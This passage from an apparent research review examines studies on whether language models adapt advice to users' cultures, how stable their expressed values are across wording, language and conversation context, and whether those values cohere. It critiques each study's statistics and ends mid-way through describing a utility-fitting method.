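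The nationality prompts also have the model speak as, for example, an Italian rather than advise one, and some models responded with caricature. Most of Llama 3's Russian answers contained the word "comrade", and it supported one Armenian answer with an invented proverb. Command R+, as a Russian, recommended giving up American social media and drinking vodka with friends. Gemma never mentioned the country, yet its choices on individualism correlated with the country scores at 0.32, just short of statistical significance and well above Llama 3's 0.18. How much a reply mentions a culture is a poor guide to whether the culture affected the advice.

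The country scores are open to question too. In the data that Kharchenko and colleagues used, Japan scores 62 on individualism and the United States 60, but all five models treated Americans as mostly individualist and Japanese people as mostly collectivist. The gap was widest for Command R+, which gave the individualist answer 72.4% of the time when answering as an American and 19.6% when answering as a Japanese person. Kharchenko and colleagues blame stereotypes in English-language text. But Hofstede's original scores put the United States far above Japan, and textbooks have repeated them for decades. The models may have learned this older consensus, in which case comparing their answers with the newer scores makes them seem less accurate than they are.

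Answers on long-term orientation varied little, which left little for a country to explain. More than 80% favored the long-term side in every language and with both kinds of prompt, even for countries with low scores, such as Georgia and Mongolia. The correlations on this dimension were all between −0.13 and 0.08.

Kharchenko and colleagues conclude that the models can distinguish countries' values but don't consistently act on the differences. They base the first claim on how accurately each model's results sorted the countries into high and low scorers. On uncertainty avoidance, GPT-4 reached 72% with nationality prompts, but labeling every country high would have scored 69%, since 25 of the 36 countries score above 50. It did better on individualism, with 78% against 56% for labeling every country collectivist. But these figures appear to come from the same advice as the correlations,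 so they can't show that a model has knowledge it doesn't apply. Showing that would require testing a model's knowledge separately from its behavior.

### Knowing where a user is from and acting on it

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested cultural adaptation using units of measurement. They chose units because each country has a standard, so answers are either right or wrong, and because adapting a temperature to someone's nationality is less likely to offend than adapting moral advice.

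In the dataset by Miao and colleagues, a user chats with an assistant about a picture, for example of a thermometer, and finally asks what temperature it shows. A French user should get the answer in Celsius and an American one in Fahrenheit. The conversation is the same for all ten countries except for two details that hint at where the user lives, such as a shop (Fnac for France, Flipkart for India), a first name or the format of a phone number. The researchers also prepared versions with no hints, with one hint, and with the user's country stated outright.

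They gave each conversation to the models with two separate tasks. In the first, the model had to name the user's country. In the second, it had to answer the question about the picture, with an instruction to suit the user's cultural background, and only the unit counted towards the score. The two tasks correspond to the two parts of this equation:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, country) × P(country | conversation)

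The sum runs over all the countries the user might come from. For example, a conversation might make it 90% likely that the user is French and 10% likely that she is American. A model that gives every French user Celsius and every American Fahrenheit should then answer in Celsius with a probability of 90%. A model can estimate the country perfectly and still fail if it would give the same answer for any country.

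With one hint, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost perfect. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. They were right 30 to 60% of the time without hints, and even with two hints they chose the right units much less often than they named the right country. These figures may still overstate how well the models adapt, because most of the ten countries use metric units. By the dataset's counts, a model that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and dollars would be right about 74% of the time. Stating the user's country outright narrowed the gap between naming the country and choosing the right units for every model except Llama 3.2.

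Miao and colleagues then found that the models did better when allowed to reason before answering, and much better when told to begin by working out the user's background. With that instruction, the best model of each family chose the right unit at least about as often as it had named the right country. These models must therefore have known which units each country uses, but without the instruction they had not connected this knowledge with what they could tell about the user. Even with the instruction, the smaller models chose the right unit less often than they had named the right country. The largest Gemma model explicitly derived the answer from the user's background in 93% of its reasoning texts, compared with 3% for the smallest.

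People also made mistakes on this task. Annotators who had lived in the countries chose a fitting unit in 91% of conversations with users from their own country and 75% of the control conversations with American users.

### Is 6 PM afternoon or evening?

Miao and colleagues asked models questions with no right answer, which are somewhat closer to values than units are. They showed the models a clock and asked whether the time was morning, noon, afternoon, evening or night, or a basket of eggs and asked whether it held a few, some, half, most or almost all. Earlier research had found that people in different countries use such words differently.

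As they had no correct answers to compare with, they measured how often a model's answer depended on the user's country. Ten countries make 45 pairs, and the divergence score is the average over those pairs:

divergence = (1/45) × Σ P(the two countries' users get different answers)

Suppose a model calls 6 PM "evening" for users from seven countries and "afternoon" for users from the other three. Then 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs of countries differ, and the score for 6 PM is 0.47. The score measures sensitivity to the country, not accuracy, so it would be the same if the model had picked the wrong three countries for "afternoon".

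Divergence generally rose with the number of hints in the conversation, and rose further when the models had to reason about the user's background. But the changes were small. When the user stated a country in an otherwise neutral conversation, the largest Qwen model changed its answer in 2.6% of cases, the largest Gemma model in 7.3% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 8.6%.

Even these changes are weaker evidence of cultural adaptation than they seem. In its answers about clocks, Gemini reacted more to the presence of a hint than to the country it pointed to. Adding the first hint changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. The same could happen with advice. If a model gave more weight to family whenever a user mentioned any place, its advice for Jakarta would look culturally adapted when compared with its advice for no particular place. Only a comparison with its advice for Boston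 would show that the model gave family more weight in both cities.

Every answer in this study was a few words in a fixed format. The results show that a model can identify a user's country and have learned its conventions without using them, but they don't show how often this happens in longer advice. Nobody can look up the Indonesian answer to the woman's question the way they can look up which unit of temperature Indonesia uses.

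### Whether models know how norms differ

The instruction to work out the user's background could help only because the models had already learned the units, but they may have learned only some of the relevant social norms.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate how appropriate people in a named society consider certain behaviour. They compared the estimates with the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated behaviour in 150 scenarios from −2.5 to 2.5. The scenarios combine 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations. The models had to estimate the society's average rating for each scenario. This tests what models can report about other people's norms, but does not directly measure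 the values in their free writing.

The main result concerns compression, meaning that differences between societies come out smaller in the models' output than in human data. Eriksson and colleagues measured it for each scenario with a ratio of standard deviations, the usual measure of spread:

compression ratio = spread of the model's estimates across societies ÷ spread of the survey averages across societies

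A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's estimates differ between societies as much as the survey answers do. They also calculated how well the estimates matched the survey on which societies accept the behaviour more and which less. The last column of the table, the product of the two averages, shows roughly how much a model's estimate rises, on average, for a society whose people rate a behaviour one point more acceptable than people elsewhere do.

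| Model | Compression ratio | Correlation with the survey across societies | Rise in the estimate per point in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Differences between societies were less than half as large in all four models' ratings as in the survey. Eriksson and colleagues first found this with GPT-5 and registered it as a prediction before testing the other three. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings over the scenarios more widely than people did, so avoiding extreme numbers does not explain the smaller differences between societies.

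Compression alone does not show that a model has knowledge missing from its answers, because estimates based on little information should stay close to the average. If estimates correlate with the truth at 0.27, squared error is smallest when their spread is 0.27 times the true spread. GPT-5's ratio was 0.49, so its estimates varied too much across societies, given how poorly they predicted which societies differ in which direction. The same is true of the other three models, even after Eriksson and colleagues corrected for noise in the survey and in the models' answers. The low correlations are therefore a more serious finding than the compression, because exaggerating every reported difference would not raise them.

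The models were fairly accurate at ranking societies by their tolerance of kissing and flirting, but poor at ranking them by their tolerance of talking or reading a newspaper. They did better on behaviours that people criticise as vulgar, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ over these. If so, models may also be more accurate about differences in family duty than about newspaper reading, since writing about culture often covers family duty, but the scenarios don't test this.

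Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. They repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the compression ratio moved 22% to 69% of the way to 1. So the models had some knowledge that the English prompts didn't bring out, but not much. When they asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, the additional differences were more accurate for only two models. No model reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

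They did not have the models reason step by step, the method that had worked best for Miao and colleagues. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning, and Gemini used as little as its settings allow. Some of the shortfall might disappear if the models recalled information about a society before answering.

About 70% of the survey's participants were students, and none of the samples was nationally representative. However, the differences between societies on three broader values correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those in representative surveys. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

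### Morals drawn from the same stories

Two studies of narrative come closer to free writing. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) gave people and models summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and asked them to write the moral of each story. They machine-translated every summary into 14 languages, and three people per language wrote a moral for each, giving 588 human morals. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to answer as a native speaker from the country in question.

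Wu and Piper used software to convert each moral into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar any two were. GPT-4o's and Gemini's morals were closer to the human ones than two people's morals were to each other. But for a given story, the models' morals varied much less from language to language than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice".

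Wu and Piper interpret this as a loss of cultural diversity, but their figures suggest that much of it comes from comparing many people with a single model. Morals that two people wrote in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Those that two people wrote in the same language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference that chance could explain. So nearly all the variety among the human morals came from individuals rather than culture. Because each pair of human morals had two authors and GPT-4o wrote all of its own, the model would look less diverse even if it reproduced every cultural difference. A fairer test would compare how much more similar morals are within a language than between languages, first for people and then for several independent answers from the model.

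The analysis of values is weak in a different way, because the measured gap between people and models depends heavily on the scorer. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini label each moral with whichever of Schwartz's ten values it expressed. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the models' morals, a gap of more than 33 points. Gemini found none in 4.8% and 0.1%, a gap of less than 5 points. The two scorers did largely agree on which values were common. With both, the models overused popular values such as security and benevolence and underused rarer ones such as power and hedonism, a finding that is safer than any of the percentages.

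In a further test with five of the stories, people from the 14 countries preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those written by people from their own country. When they chose between human morals, they slightly favoured the ones from their own culture. Readers can evidently prefer a moral that suits almost anyone, even if it doesn't reflect any particular culture.

### Norms that GPT-4o writes and norms that it rates

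In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) took 20 film plots each from China, India, Iran and the United States. They asked people with a background in each country to write down the social norms in its plots, in short sentences such as "It is immoral to carry on an affair while being married". GPT-4o did the same, once with no mention of a culture and once as someone with the relevant cultural background. Other people from the four countries then rated all the norms.

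GPT-4o's norms were rated about as accurate as the human ones, except for a gap of 0.2 points on a five-point scale for China, but less specific to the culture. Norms such as "be honest with your family" are accurate almost everywhere, so a model can score well on accuracy by avoiding anything local. Human norms were not very specific either, as average specificity ratings in all conditions fell between 1.7 and 2.8 out of 5.

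Naming the culture did not significantly change how accurate or specific GPT-4o's norms were. This may be partly because the plots already indicated the culture through names, places and customs. Even so, GPT-4o wrote less specific norms than people did, whether or not the prompt named the culture.

In a second task, GPT-4o rated norms instead of writing them, and the named country strongly affected its ratings. It mostly predicted that a Chinese person would disagree that it is bad to work all the time, but Chinese annotators moderately agreed. It also predicted that Iranians would strongly agree that living alone as a young bachelor is discouraged, but their actual opinions varied widely. Liu and colleagues mainly tested norms that people had judged especially stereotypical, and added a few, including the one about work, because their opposites are stereotypes. The examples therefore don't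 show how often GPT-4o makes such errors, but they do show that it associated different views with these countries, which had not appeared in its writing.

Liu and colleagues think that training against offensive content hides the stereotypes without removing them. If so, the same training may also suppress accurate local detail, because raters tended to find the more specific norms more stereotypical, with a correlation of 0.46 across human and GPT-4o norms combined. A model that learns to avoid stereotypes by staying general would produce roughly the norms that GPT-4o wrote.

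### Knowledge, inference or application

A model can fail to adapt its advice because it doesn't know how a culture differs, because it can't tell which culture is relevant, or because it doesn't use what it knows. The second reason explains the least of the evidence here. Nationality prompts state the nationality directly, yet most of the correlations that Kharchenko and colleagues found with them were still weak. In the conversations about units, two small hints were enough to identify the country almost every time.

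Inferring the culture may matter more when language is the only cue. Command R+ had a correlation of 0.46 on individualism when the prompt named the country, and −0.13 when the prompt was only written in the country's language. The model had some usable knowledge that it did not use when given only the language. However, the lower correlation may just mean that it understood the translated dilemmas less well. In a small trial by Miao and colleagues with Korean, French and Portuguese conversations about prices, a Qwen model had almost no trouble identifying the country from the language, but still gave 29% of the prices in dollars when there were no other hints.

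That is a failure to apply knowledge. The results for units are the clearest example, because the models gave the right answer as soon as an instruction made them connect two things they already knew. GPT-4o's results for norms fit this description less closely. It distinguished between countries when rating norms but hardly at all when writing them, but its picture of China was partly wrong, so applying it more fully would not have made the writing more accurate.

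Getting models to better apply their knowledge of values and norms would help only as far as that knowledge is accurate, and their estimates of everyday norms suggest that it often isn't. Even when Eriksson and colleagues named the society and asked directly, the models' estimates only weakly matched the differences in what societies accept. A model that faithfully applied this knowledge in its advice would often adapt in the wrong direction.

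A lack of adaptation may also not always be a failure. A thermometer reading in the wrong unit is of little use to anyone, but the woman in Jakarta may not want the advice that the average Indonesian would give. To find out why a model gives her the same reply it gives a woman in Boston, researchers would have to run three separate tests on the same set of dilemmas, asking the model what people in each country tend to recommend, where the writer of each message probably lives, and what it would advise. None of these five studies ran all three tests.

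## How wording, language and conversation change the values expressed

Researchers who name a country in a prompt are trying to change the model's answer, but answers also change when nobody intends it. The woman with the job offer might repeat her question tomorrow, put it more bluntly, ask it in Indonesian instead of English, or ask it at the end of a chat about chess. None of this changes her problem, so a model with stable values should give her much the same advice each time.

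A model can be stable in one of these respects and unstable in another. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two of them using terms from psychometrics. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, while parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of a prompt that differ only in details that should not matter.

### Repeating the same question

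Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) that models have a stable core of values even though their answers fluctuate. They demonstrate the fluctuation with a task from TweetEval in which the model reads a tweet and predicts which emoji its author added. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered each item five times at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps randomness fairly low. Both were highly consistent on maths problems, but on more than half of the tweets their five answers were not all the same.

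A near-tie between two emojis is enough to make a model's choice vary between runs. A temperature of 0.2 raises each option's probability to the fifth power, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If a model initially gives one emoji 80% and another 20%, all five runs will almost always agree. At 60% and 40%, they agree about 54% of the time, and at 52% and 48%, only about 9% of the time. Many tweets would suit a red heart and a pink heart equally well, so the models may have had no strong preference.

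The task is also a poor measure of values, since choosing between two heart emojis doesn't put one priority above another. Each model chose its most common emoji much more often than that emoji was correct, with a gap of 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues call this "rigidity" and take it as a sign of a stable inner orientation. But the text of a tweet often doesn't determine the emoji. If the most likely emoji were correct 35% of the time, an ideal guesser would choose it every time and have a gap of 0.65. A large gap can therefore result from guessing well with limited information rather than from resisting correction.

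Zhang and colleagues' survey experiment is more relevant. They put 150,000 queries, spread over 625 scenarios, to each of 106 models. They converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 people to the World Values Survey, into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They compared each model's distribution of scores with each country's using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the nearest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from a difference in averages rather than in spread.

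Zhang and colleagues see evidence of a fixed core in the fact that 11 of the 21 models they present in detail also varied less than the population of any country. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because a country's spread comes mostly from disagreement between people. A model could vary less than a whole country and still be much less consistent than any one person in it. A better comparison would be with how much one person's answers vary between two sittings. The models also differed greatly in how much they varied, with dispersion scores ranging from 0.065 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6. Since the queries covered hundreds of scenarios, these scores reflect both random sampling and the effects of context.

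Answers to the same question can also shift over several days, because companies can change a model without changing its name. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) describes simulations in which models decided whether to give to a partner. When the models had no information about the partner, the rate of giving rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, under the same model name. Most of the differences between experimental conditions kept their direction. For example, a report about the partner still reduced giving. Comparing English and Indonesian prompts on the same day is therefore safer than comparing today's individualism score with last month's.

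### Tone and phrasing

Earlier work had already found cultural tests of models unreliable, including *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to separate the effect of wording from that of chance. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, all in English, and measured two kinds of variation:

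- The seed deviation is the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random draws.
- The prompt deviation is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the instructions. These combine ten ways of telling the model that it is a human respondent with three tones.

The neutral tone simply announces a survey question, the friendly one adds phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the one they call combative asks for a direct and decisive answer. The question itself stays the same. Nguyen and Ahmad then calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

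noise-to-signal ratio = (seed deviation + prompt deviation) ÷ spread between models

The spread between models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. Qwen2.5-7B's answers about national pride, on a scale from 1 to 4, had a seed deviation of 0.48 and a prompt deviation of 0.50, and the spread between models was 0.70. The ratio is (0.48 + 0.50) ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4. Nguyen and Ahmad treat anything above 1 as a failure, since the noise in one model's answers is then larger than the typical difference between models.

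Three of the 120 pairs of model and question were excluded because the model refused to answer. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the remaining 117, or 42%. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini on only two, so the larger model was not more reliable. AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, had the worst ratio, 5.56, on the abortion question.

The formula adds the two deviations directly, which makes the test easier to fail. For independent sources of variation, the standard method is to add the squares of the deviations and take the square root. For Qwen2.5-7B and national pride, this gives √(0.48² + 0.50²) = 0.69 and a ratio of 0.99, which narrowly passes. Nguyen and Ahmad mention this alternative and say they chose the sum as an upper limit on the noise. With the alternative, calculated from their rounded published figures, about 37 of the 117 pairs (32%) still have a ratio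 above 1. GPT-4o also ran at its default temperature throughout, so its prompt deviation probably already includes some variation from random sampling, which the sum would count twice.

The denominator is a more serious problem. Nguyen and Ahmad call the spread between models the "cultural signal", but it doesn't involve any human culture. If the 12 models gave nearly the same average answer on national pride, with a spread of only 0.10, Qwen2.5-7B's ratio would rise from 1.4 to almost 10 without any change in its own answers. So if models share a default, as some researchers believe, their agreement will look like noise. Dividing by the spread between countries would show whether the noise is large enough to confuse one culture with another.

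A ratio can also be low even when a model's answers vary widely between prompts. On how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer to the first prompt differed from its answers to 25 of the other 29 prompts. Its ratio was only 0.57 because the models disagreed so much with one another that the denominator was large. Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, which made its seed deviation zero on every question, so its true ratios may be higher.

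The ratio also describes single answers, and an average over many prompts is more precise. If the 30 prompts were a random sample of possible wordings, a standard deviation of 0.50 across prompts would give the average a standard error of only about 0.09. Many models that can't be told apart by one answer could therefore still be told apart by their averages. But averaging would not help if all the prompts shared a tone that pushed answers in one direction.

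On average, both a friendly and a combative tone moved models towards the secular and self-expressive corner of the map. Mistral-7B shifted furthest from its neutral position, by 2.41 map units, a distance comparable to that between some countries. This was an extreme case, and Mistral-7B was erratic in other ways. It gave a usable answer to the question about God with only 18 of the 30 prompts, and those answers had a standard deviation of 3.74 on a ten-point scale. A few questions like this may account for much of its movement.

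Qwen2.5-3B's position moved by at most 0.11 units, and the model gave the same answer to every usable prompt on nine of the ten questions. But that position is hard to believe, because the model scored 3.96 on the secular-rational axis, where only one other model, a smaller one from the same family, scored above 2.11. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that a low ratio shows that an answer is repeatable, not that it reflects a culture.

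Changing a few words in a question can matter as much as tone. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B sometimes refused to answer the original wording. With that phrase, God was the least reliable of the ten topics, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to asking how important God is, the median fell to 0.95.

All 30 prompts tell the model that it is a person, an individual or a world citizen. The experiment therefore measures how consistently models answer when playing an unspecified human, and they may not be equally consistent when giving advice as themselves. A shift after a request for candour also does not necessarily show a change in values. A model's "combative" answer could be the same opinion with less hedging, just as people may answer a blunt interviewer less cautiously without having changed their minds.

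### Changing the language of the prompt

Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, compared the effect of changing the language with that of reordering the answer options. They had each of six models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as 54 imaginary people who differed in nationality, age and gender. They asked each question ten times per person and averaged the answers, which removes most of the random variation. They ran the questionnaire in English, in English with the options reordered, and in Chinese.

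The score for each change is the average distance between the profiles in the two versions, minus the average distance between nationalities within one version, divided by the average distance between the same countries in Hofstede's human data. A score of 1 means that the distance between versions exceeds the distance between nationalities by as much as those countries differ from each other in Hofstede's data.

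| Model | Options reordered | English changed to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 1.36 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models express similar values within a language and different ones across languages. The figures support this for four of the six models. For Mixtral, language mattered no more than the order of the options, and for Qwen 14B it mattered much less than the order did. The average across all six models is 0.82 for language and 0.57 for reordering the options, which is high for a change that has nothing to do with values.

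The consistency that Zhong and colleagues describe within a language is also weaker evidence of stable values than it seems, because it partly reflects how little the models adjusted their answers to a respondent's nationality. Answers stayed similar when the imaginary respondents changed, nationality included. The models showed much smaller differences between the nine nationalities than Hofstede found between the real countries.

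Zhong and colleagues suggest that the models learned different values from their English and Chinese training texts, but some models may have understood the Chinese questions less well. About 7% of the Chinese answers from the 7B version of Llama 2 and 24% of those from the 13B version were unrecognisable, so the researchers had both models answer in English. The model with the largest apparent change of values (1.36) was one of those with the weakest Chinese. Negru and colleagues later found far fewer differences between English and Chinese in newer models, though they used debate statements instead of this questionnaire.

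Prompting a model in a different language could change its answers without bringing them closer to those of that language's speakers. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested for this by comparing the effect of prompt language with that of explicit cultural framing, which tells the model to answer from a particular country's perspective. They asked ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, with and without the framing.

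Framing and language both changed the answers, but framing brought them closer to those of people in the country than language did. Combining the two worked no better than framing in English. If Dutch prompts gave a model access to Dutch values that English prompts could not reach, the combination should have done better. The language therefore added either something the framing had already supplied or something unrelated to Dutch values. Eriksson and colleagues did find a small gain from using local languages when the prompt already named the society, but they asked models to estimate other people's norms rather than answer for themselves.

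Changing the language or framing did not change the models' answers very much. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that all ten models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Such small shifts around one position fit a model with a fairly strong default better than one with 11 separate sets of values.

More recent models also respond unevenly to country cues. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* covers four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), which answered 101 questions based on the World Values Survey in 13 pairings of a language with a country. It compares prompts that indicated a country only through their language with prompts that also named the country, as the home of either the user or a character the model played. Naming the country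 often changed the answers substantially, but not always towards the answers of people who live there.

Language may also affect which considerations go into a model's judgement. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used models' scores on a questionnaire about moral foundations, such as care for others, to predict their decisions in moral dilemmas. The relationship between scores and decisions differed between languages, with little sign of a common pattern. A model's advice could therefore favour independence equally in English and Indonesian on average, but for different reasons and in different dilemmas. Comparing one individualism score for each language would miss these differences.

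### After a conversation about something else

The idea that completely unrelated text can change a model's values comes from Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They gave a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 questionnaires on Schwartz's ten values and Hofstede's six dimensions, and varied what surrounded the questions in three ways:

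- A short conversation came first, with GPT-4 playing the user, about chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke.
- The question appeared in a different format: as a chat message, as Python or C++ code, in a configuration file, or in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents.
- The opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article came first, about classical music, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae or gospel.

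All 16 value scores differed significantly between conversations and between formats, and 13 differed significantly between the music paragraphs. A difference counted as significant if it was larger than the scatter within each context would explain, and the threshold was stricter than usual to allow for the number of tests. For instance, indulgence scores were higher after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar, and benevolence scores were lower for questions in C++ than for questions in a chat.

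Kovač and colleagues also compared the size of these changes with changes in people, using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups. The largest human change they found was 0.53, and the largest for GPT-3.5 was 5.86, when C++ replaced the chat format. The two figures are not directly comparable because their standard deviations measure different kinds of variation. In the human studies, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another. GPT-3.5 was a single respondent, and its standard deviation came from 50 random orderings of the answer options. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 1 point and the model's had one of 0.1, a half-point shift would give a Cohen's d of 0.5 for people and 5 for the model.

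Another of their measures avoids this problem. It correlates one respondent's scores for the ten Schwartz values between two occasions. A respondent is either a person or a model given the options in one particular order. A correlation of 1 means that the relative priorities are the same both times. The table compares some of the model's results with those from long-term studies of people.

| Respondent | What changed | Average correlation |
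|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Chat format or C++ code | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | Conversation about jokes or grammar | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | Paragraph on gospel or heavy metal | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | Conversation about a poem or grammar | 0.90 |
| Young adults | Eight years, from age 20 | 0.59 |
| Swedish soldiers | A six-month tour in Afghanistan | 0.75 |
| Children aged 10 to 12 | Three months | 0.83 |

By this measure, the C++ format almost completely erased the model's order of priorities. But a user asking for advice would not write her question as a program, and conversational replies are rare in code, so the format was unfamiliar to the model. The music paragraphs hardly changed the order, although most of their effects were statistically significant. No pair of genres scored below 0.77.

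Most of the disturbance in the conversations came from the jokes. The four pairs that include them average about 0.46, and the other six average about 0.78. A joke may be more relevant than it seems, because it sets a playful tone, and an answer can continue in that tone without showing different priorities.

In a later study, *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) asked 21 models from six families about Schwartz's values after short conversations on the same five topics. Without an assigned character, the best models kept their priorities in a quite stable order. The average correlation between topics was 0.84 for the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral and 0.73 for Qwen 72B, but only 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 0.17 for its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Every tuned model was more stable than its base version, so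 post-training may create or strengthen a steady default.

The values that models expressed when playing assigned characters were much less stable. Kovač and colleagues had the models play 60 characters from Tolkien's novels and, separately, 50 real people. After each conversation, the researchers ranked the characters on each value, for example from most to least traditional, and checked whether the ranking stayed the same from topic to topic. Mixtral had the most stable rankings for the Tolkien characters, with an average correlation of 0.43. In the human studies, the equivalent figure was 0.57 over two years of childhood and 0.66 over eight years of early adulthood.

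Kovač and colleagues found that Mixtral's characters also drifted towards a similar profile as conversations grew longer, making them harder to tell apart. The correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, while the order of priorities within each character stayed fairly stable. This is evidence that Mixtral's default values were steadier than those it took on for a role, and that it returned to something like a default without being asked.

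The researchers also gave the characters decisions to make. The highest correlation between topics was 0.31 for how many of ten coins to give a beggar, 0.16 for whether to return a bag the character had found, and 0.68 for how much time to spend on religion. In the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence gave more, as expected, but the correlations were all below 0.3. Stable questionnaire answers are therefore weak evidence of consistent behavior.

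Neither study by Kovač and colleagues includes a model released after January 2024. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tests some later models in simulated societies whose members have value profiles from the World Values Survey. The members' values rarely changed over repeated conversations. With GPT-4o, only 1.9% drifted by the stricter of two criteria.

This low rate of drift may not contradict the result for Mixtral, because the design makes drift hard to detect. It compares the values in a member's first two conversations with those in its full history, which includes those two conversations. If a model loses its assigned values at the very start, the loss doesn't count as drift. Many members with moderate profiles ended up closer to the traditional and survival ends of the map than their assigned values would place them. The low rate therefore shows that the models kept the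 positions they first took, which were not always the ones they had been assigned.

### What people do too

People's answers also depend on what has just happened to them. Kovač and colleagues cite an experiment in which teenagers watched a 33-minute film of nature and adventure and then rated conformity about half a standard deviation lower. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 people filled in a values questionnaire three times, and talking to a language model temporarily shifted their priorities towards personal focus, meaning values that serve oneself more than others. These people had discussed dilemmas, and the film was meant to promote certain values, so neither case is equivalent to a chat about chess. But a model whose priorities moved a little after a conversation about someone's family would be behaving much as people do.

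Zhong and colleagues point to experiments in which multilingual people adapted their answers to the language of the questionnaire. Similarly, a model that reliably gave more family-minded advice in Indonesian than in English could still have two stable sets of values, one for each language. If the difference came and went with the order of the options, that would be evidence against stable values even within each language.

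Random variation is the hardest kind to interpret. A model that gives almost equal weight to the arguments for taking the job and for staying may recommend either in different runs, which would make its value weak rather than unstable. Researchers could exclude such cases by first finding dilemmas in which a model gives the same advice in, say, 95 out of 100 runs, and only then changing the tone, the language or the preceding conversation. If a chat about chess reversed the advice even in those dilemmas, a near-tie could not explain the reversal.

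## Whether expressed values form a coherent whole

Even a model that always told the woman to take the job might not have coherent values. Suppose a man asks it whether to marry the woman he loves or the one his parents have chosen. If its advice to him is unrelated to its advice about the job, calling the model individualist only restates its advice about the job. A value helps explain a model's answers only if it also predicts answers on issues nobody has asked about yet.

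Researchers have looked for two kinds of coherence, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the other. A model is logically coherent if its preferences don't contradict each other, so that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. The second kind, which is the one that matters for this report's question, requires a model's answers on different issues to follow from a smaller number of values.

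### Fitting a utility function to choices

The best-known case for coherence rests mainly on the logical sense. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a national carbon tax in the United States or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. They found it as follows:

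1. They showed a model two outcomes and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually repeated this ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes. The combined answers give the probability that the model prefers one to the other.
2. They assigned each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering.
3. They adjusted all these numbers until they reproduced the observed choices as closely as possible.
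4. As 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. They concentrated on outcomes that had similar utilities or had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the numbers after each round.
5. They checked whether the numbers predicted choices that they had left out of the fitting.

The third step uses this formula:

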